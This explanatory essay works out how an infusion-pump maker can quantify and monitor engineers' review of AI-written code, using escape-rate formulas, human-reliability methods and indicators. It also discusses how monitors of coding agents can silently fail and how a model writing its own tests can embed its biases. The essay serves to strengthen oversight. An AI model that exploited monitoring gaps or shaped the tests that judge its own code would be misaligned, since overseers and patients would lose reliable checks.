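The firm has to define "read" before it can count anything. Suppose it decides that a reviewer has read a change if they opened every altered file and can explain what the change does. Someone outside the team then picks approvals at random, checks the software's record of which files the reviewer opened, and asks the reviewer about the change within a day or two.

An easy first check is to look at how long each approval took. An engineer who approved a 600-line change forty seconds after opening it can't have read it. Counting such approvals gives an upper bound on the compliance rate, although the true rate could be much lower.

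The sample also has to be large enough. If engineers had read 88 of 100 sampled changes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 93%. If they had read 352 of 400, also 88%, the range would be 84% to 91%. A firm that merges many trivial changes should sample the risky ones more heavily, since a good overall rate can hide a poor one for the dose software.

### Recalculating the claim

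Suppose the firm merges 2,000 AI-written changes a quarter, of which 4 are hazardous. When engineers read a hazardous change, they catch the fault 90% of the time. Tests catch 80% of the hazardous changes that remain. Let $H$ be the number of hazardous changes, $q$ the share of changes that engineers read, $r$ the share of faults they catch when they read, and $t$ the share of the remaining faults that the tests catch. The expected number of hazardous changes that escape both checks is

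$$E = H\,(1 - qr)\,(1 - t)$$

If engineers read everything, they miss a tenth of the 4 hazardous changes, and the tests miss a fifth of those:

$$4 \times (1 - 1 \times 0.9) \times 0.2 = 0.08$$

If they read 60% of the changes, chosen at random, they catch only 54% of the hazardous ones:

$$4 \times (1 - 0.6 \times 0.9) \times 0.2 \approx 0.37$$

Now suppose a better AI model triples the volume to 6,000 changes, with 12 hazardous ones, and compliance falls to 30%:

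$$12 \times (1 - 0.3 \times 0.9) \times 0.2 \approx 1.75$$

The firm has gone from one escape about every three years to one about every seven weeks. The extra volume multiplies the risk by 3 and the skipped reading by 7.3, a combined increase of about 22 times. Yet the engineers now read 1,800 changes a quarter, up from 1,200 when compliance was 60%.

These figures assume that engineers skip changes at random. If they skip the hard ones, and the hard ones are more often hazardous, $q$ has to be the share of *hazardous* changes that they read, which may be much lower than the share of all changes that they read.

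| | Skipped at random | Hazardous changes half as likely to get a read | No hazardous change gets a read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 changes, 60% read | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 6,000 changes, 30% read | 1.75 | 2.08 | 2.40 |

Clustering can also help the firm. If engineers skip only the help text, a compliance rate of 60% gives the same 0.08 escapes a quarter as full compliance. A 60% rate could therefore mean anything from 0.08 to 0.80 escapes, and the firm can't narrow that range without finding out what its engineers skip.

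Hard changes may also be harder to test. If the tests catch only 60% of the faults in them, every figure in the table doubles. But readers and tests may tend to catch the same obvious faults. Skipping the reading would then do less damage than the formula implies, but the firm would have been less safe at full compliance than it thought.

The same formula gives the lowest compliance rate at which the claim is true. Suppose the assurance case claims no more than 0.2 escapes a quarter, or one every fifteen months, though a real pump maker would probably want far fewer. At 2,000 changes a quarter, engineers have to read at least 83% of them. If they had read 88% of a sample, a sample of 100 changes would be too small to show that they meet this threshold, but a sample of 400 would be large enough. At 6,000 changes a quarter, the claim would be false even if engineers read every change, because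 the expected number of escapes would still be 0.24.

### Methods built for error

Other industries already have ways of estimating how often people fail. In chemical plants, engineers use layer of protection analysis. They start with how often something goes wrong, $f_0$, and multiply it by the chance that each independent safeguard fails:

$$f = f_0 \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

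The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety set out the usual conventions for counting safeguards in a 2001 book. A safeguard counts as a layer only if it can prevent the harm by itself, doesn't depend on the other layers or on whatever started the problem, and can be audited. Training and written procedures normally don't count on their own. Analysts may count a person responding to a clear alarm with enough time to act, but they typically assume that the person fails at least 1 time in 10.

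By that convention, the pump firm's 90% catch rate is about the most it could claim for its reviewers. At 60% compliance, the review misses 46% of hazardous changes, so it is too unreliable to count as a layer. An analyst would leave it out and calculate $4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$ escapes a quarter. Leaving the review out is a sensible starting point for any firm that hasn't measured compliance.

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, gives a more detailed estimate. Jeremy Williams developed it in the 1980s. The assessor picks the generic kind of task that fits best, which comes with a basic error probability $P_0$, then adjusts it for conditions that make errors more likely:

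$$P = P_0 \times \prod_i \left[(m_i - 1)\,a_i + 1\right]$$

Here $m_i$ is the largest factor by which condition $i$ can multiply the error probability, and $a_i$ is the assessor's rating, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the condition applies.

A nurse checking a pump's dose setting is doing a routine, well-practised task, which has a basic error probability of 0.02 in HEART. Shortage of time can multiply that probability by up to 11. If the assessor thinks a fifth of that effect applies, the multiplier is $(11 - 1) \times 0.2 + 1 = 3$, and the probability rises to 0.06. HEART also has a condition for an incentive to use a more dangerous procedure, with a maximum multiplier of 2. Applied in full, it raises the probability to 0.12.

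Even an incentive at full strength only doubles the chance of failure. That may be reasonable for someone who is trying to do the check, but it is far too small an increase for someone who has stopped. In the cockpit audits, pilots continued 97% of unstable approaches. Doubling a small error probability could not produce a rate that high.

Both methods also work best when failures are scattered, but skipped reads cluster around deadlines. Violations can become more common over time, but an assessor using HEART gives the task one probability and may not revisit it for years.

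The functional resonance method is designed for gradual drift, but it has a similar limit. Carlucci and colleagues, who used it alongside two other methods, note that it assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. That covers an engineer who skims because there are too many changes, but probably not someone who makes the software mark a change as read when they haven't read it.

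The firm can still use methods such as HEART to help estimate how often engineers miss a fault when they do read a change ($1 - r$), but it has to observe directly how often they read changes.

### Premises that fail together

The pump firm can ask what would happen to each premise on its list in the two weeks before a late release. Engineers would skim, testers would run only the quick tests, and somebody would ask the administrator to lift the merge lock for the weekend. If several premises would fail under the same deadline pressure, the firm shouldn't treat them as independent.

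Suppose that in the first three quarters of the year, engineers read 90% of the 2,000 changes and tests catch 80% of the remaining faults. Both figures fall to 50% during a big release in the fourth quarter.

| | Expected escapes |
|---|---|
| Each normal quarter | 0.15 |
| The release quarter | 1.10 |
| True average per quarter | 0.39 |
| Average calculated from the yearly rates | 0.31 |

A firm that calculates the risk from its yearly averages (80% reading and 72.5% testing) underestimates it by about a fifth. More importantly, it doesn't notice that one quarter carries about seven times the risk of the others. It could bring in reviewers from another product for that quarter, or postpone the release.

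Premises can also fail together slowly. Carlucci and colleagues describe how an AI model that writes more and more of the tests and documentation builds its own biases into the standards that people use to judge its code. If the model misunderstands how the pump measures flow, it may make the same mistake in the dose software and its test. The firm could have somebody who hasn't seen the code write the tests.

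### Choosing a remedy

German guidance on machine guards first addresses people's motives for defeating them. Ausschuss für Betriebssicherheit's *TRBS 1151* (2015), a technical rule on workplace safety, requires employers to find and remove the causes of tampering. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025) advises manufacturers to remove the incentive to defeat a guard, make it harder to defeat, and have the control system detect tampering. DGUV also warns that if defeating a device takes little time or material, people may do it even when they gain very little.

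The pump firm could narrow its rule so that it takes less time to follow. Suppose 800 of its 2,000 changes affect only the help text, and software can confirm that they touch nothing else. If the firm exempts them, 1,200 changes remain, which is the number its engineers already read at 60% compliance. If they read all 1,200, the expected escapes fall from 0.37 to 0.08 without anyone reading more. This works only if engineers spend the time on the remaining changes, so the firm has to measure compliance again afterwards.

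The firm could enforce the rule by having its software stop accepting new AI-written changes once a certain number are waiting for review. This keeps changes from piling up faster than reviewers can check them, but it reduces output whenever it takes effect, so the firm also has to track how often somebody raises the limit.

An engineered control can help more than either. If a mechanical flow limiter prevents harm from 95% of the faults that escape, then even with 6,000 changes and 30% compliance, about 0.09 harmful faults a quarter get past all the controls. But a limiter does nothing when a pump stops delivering a drug, so the firm would need a separate safeguard for that.

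Monitoring limits how long the firm goes on relying on a false premise, although it doesn't catch any faults itself. If compliance drops from 100% to 60%, every three months at that level adds about 0.29 escapes. A firm that notices after three months takes on a quarter of the extra risk of a firm that notices after a year.

If none of these is enough, the firm has to weaken its claim. It could claim 0.4 escapes a quarter instead of 0.2, or limit the claim to quarters with no more than 2,600 changes. It also has to tell the hospitals, because they may have relied on the old claim when they bought the pumps. If the firm finds this too embarrassing, it has a good reason to return to the other remedies.

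### Indicators that reopen the case

A single test soon goes out of date, so the firm needs to track a few numbers every quarter. Carlucci and colleagues suggest several for companies that use coding agents, including the number of AI-written changes per reviewer, the quality of a sample of reviews, the number and age of exceptions, the share of agent activity that monitoring covers, and how long it takes someone to act on an alert.

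The table applies these to a pump firm that has ten reviewers and claims 0.2 escapes a quarter. Each threshold in the first three rows comes from the formula, with the other figures kept at the values the case assumes. The other thresholds are invented, and a real firm would have to justify its own.

| Indicator | What the case assumes | Reopen the case if |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per reviewer per week | 15 | More than 20 |
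| Share of changes read, in a sample of 400 | 90% | Below 87% |
| Planted faults caught, out of 50 in changes that engineers read | 45 | 41 or fewer |
| Exceptions to the reading rule | 5, none older than a month | More than 10, or any older than three months |
| Share of the AI model's sessions that the monitoring covers | 100% | Below 98%, or any gap that nobody can explain |
| Slowest response to an alert | 1 hour | More than 4 hours |

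The threshold for reading is 87% rather than 83% to allow for chance in the sample. The age of exceptions matters because an engineer may get one for an afternoon in March and still be using it in October, by which point it is a permanent change to the rule that nobody decided to make. For alerts, the firm should look at the slowest response. If people answer nine alerts in 10 minutes each and the tenth in 10 hours, the average is only 69 minutes, but an agent could do a lot of damage in those 10 hours.

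The claim can be false even when every indicator is within its threshold. With 2,500 changes, 88% of them read, and 43 of 50 planted faults caught, the expected number of escapes is 0.24. The firm should therefore also put the measured values into the formula each quarter.

Reopening the case has to have a definite consequence, or the thresholds will just produce reports. For example, the firm could require a named person to redo the calculation before the next release, and let the claim lapse if nobody does so within two weeks. The firm should choose the thresholds before it sees any results, because a manager about to miss a release date can easily find a reason why 20 changes per reviewer was too strict.

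### When the numbers mislead

People change what they do when somebody judges them by a number, and they can often improve the number without improving safety. If a manager's bonus depends on how long exceptions stay open, the manager can close an old one and open an identical one the next morning. If staff have to act on alerts within an hour, they can close the alerts unread. The number of changes per reviewer will fall if engineers ask the AI model for fewer, larger changes, so the firm should also count lines of code.

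It helps to keep these numbers out of pay and performance reviews, and to have another department collect them. The firm also needs to respond to bad results by fixing the work. An engineer who admits to skipping reads at night, and then sees the firm put a reviewer on call, is more likely to admit something else next year. *Preventing the defeating of protective devices* (Otto, 2019) gives factories a checklist that includes whether managers have clear instructions to prioritise reported incentives for tampering.

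The numbers can also be wrong when nobody is trying to make them look better, especially if the software under supervision helps produce them. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare practice's system for tasks such as scheduling, payroll and note-taking. Coding agents wrote it for an operator with no formal training in software engineering. She couldn't check the code line by line, so she relied on tests, monitors and reviews by other AI agents, and she approved each change before it went live. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and went through six months of project records.

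They found that the checks themselves failed in several ways:

- Some backup monitors confirmed that intermediate events had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result.
- A monitor mistook a legitimate long-running job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

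The pass-rate mistake is the easiest to repeat by accident. Suppose a firm has 100 checks, of which 20 have silently stopped and 76 of the other 80 pass. If its report counts only the checks still running, it gives a pass rate of 95%, although only 76% of all the checks have passed. The rate may go up if more checks stop. The pump firm would make the same mistake if its compliance figure left out a team whose reading records had stopped arriving.

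Ferris and Bonilla identify four concerns that also apply to the pump firm's indicators. A check should test the outcome that matters, so the way to check a backup is to restore it on a spare computer. There should be evidence that the check ran. Missing results should stay visible, so the firm should get its total from a source other than its monitoring log. For instance, it could compare the sessions in the log with those on the AI provider's bill. Finally, a check shouldn't be able to do harm when it is wrong. It would be annoying if a false alarm delayed a release by a day, but it could be dangerous if one automatically altered the pump's software.

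The operator learned not to trust a test just because it passed. She had failures recreated on purpose to confirm that the tests detected them. The pump firm can do the same by switching off the monitoring for one test session and seeing whether anyone notices.

The operator had helped to create both the system and its checks, so she may have judged them too kindly. Her checks were still useful, covering 69 of 84 items that Ferris and Bonilla took from published security and privacy standards. But this study of a single case can't show how often such failures happen elsewhere, or whether her methods led to fewer faults. The agents that reviewed the code also came from the same model family as the agent that wrote it, so they may have shared its blind spots.

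### Does measuring just add another rule?

Measuring compliance gives people another rule to follow. Somebody has to draw the sample, question busy engineers, and tell a manager if the assurance case no longer holds. This work takes time and may delay a release, so "somebody samples 400 changes every quarter" is itself a compliance premise. If engineers can't keep up the reading, there is reason to doubt that the sampling will last.

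Checking whether engineers read changes takes much less work than reading the changes. If reading a change takes 20 minutes, reading 2,000 a quarter takes 667 hours. If each check takes 5 minutes, 400 checks take 33 hours. One or two people can do that, and they can belong to a department that has no release date to meet.

It is also easier to notice that a quarterly measurement is missing than to tell which of 2,000 approvals came from an engineer who wasn't paying attention. If the safety claim lapses automatically without the measurement, the firm loses the claim by skipping it, which reverses the usual incentive to skip.

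A dishonest result could still arrive on time, and an outside sampler may come to share the firm's priorities, as the nuclear regulator seems to have done at Davis-Besse. The firm can reduce this risk by secretly including a few approvals that it knows nobody read, to see whether the sampler reports them. Somebody has to plant those approvals, so the firm always depends on someone. But each layer of checking is smaller than the one before, and at some point the remaining doubt about the checking matters less than the uncertainty about how many changes are hazardous.

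If a firm can't keep up even 33 hours of sampling a quarter, it has reason to doubt that the other 667 hours of reading are being done. It should then assume the reading catches nothing and check whether it can still defend its claim with 0.8 escapes a quarter.
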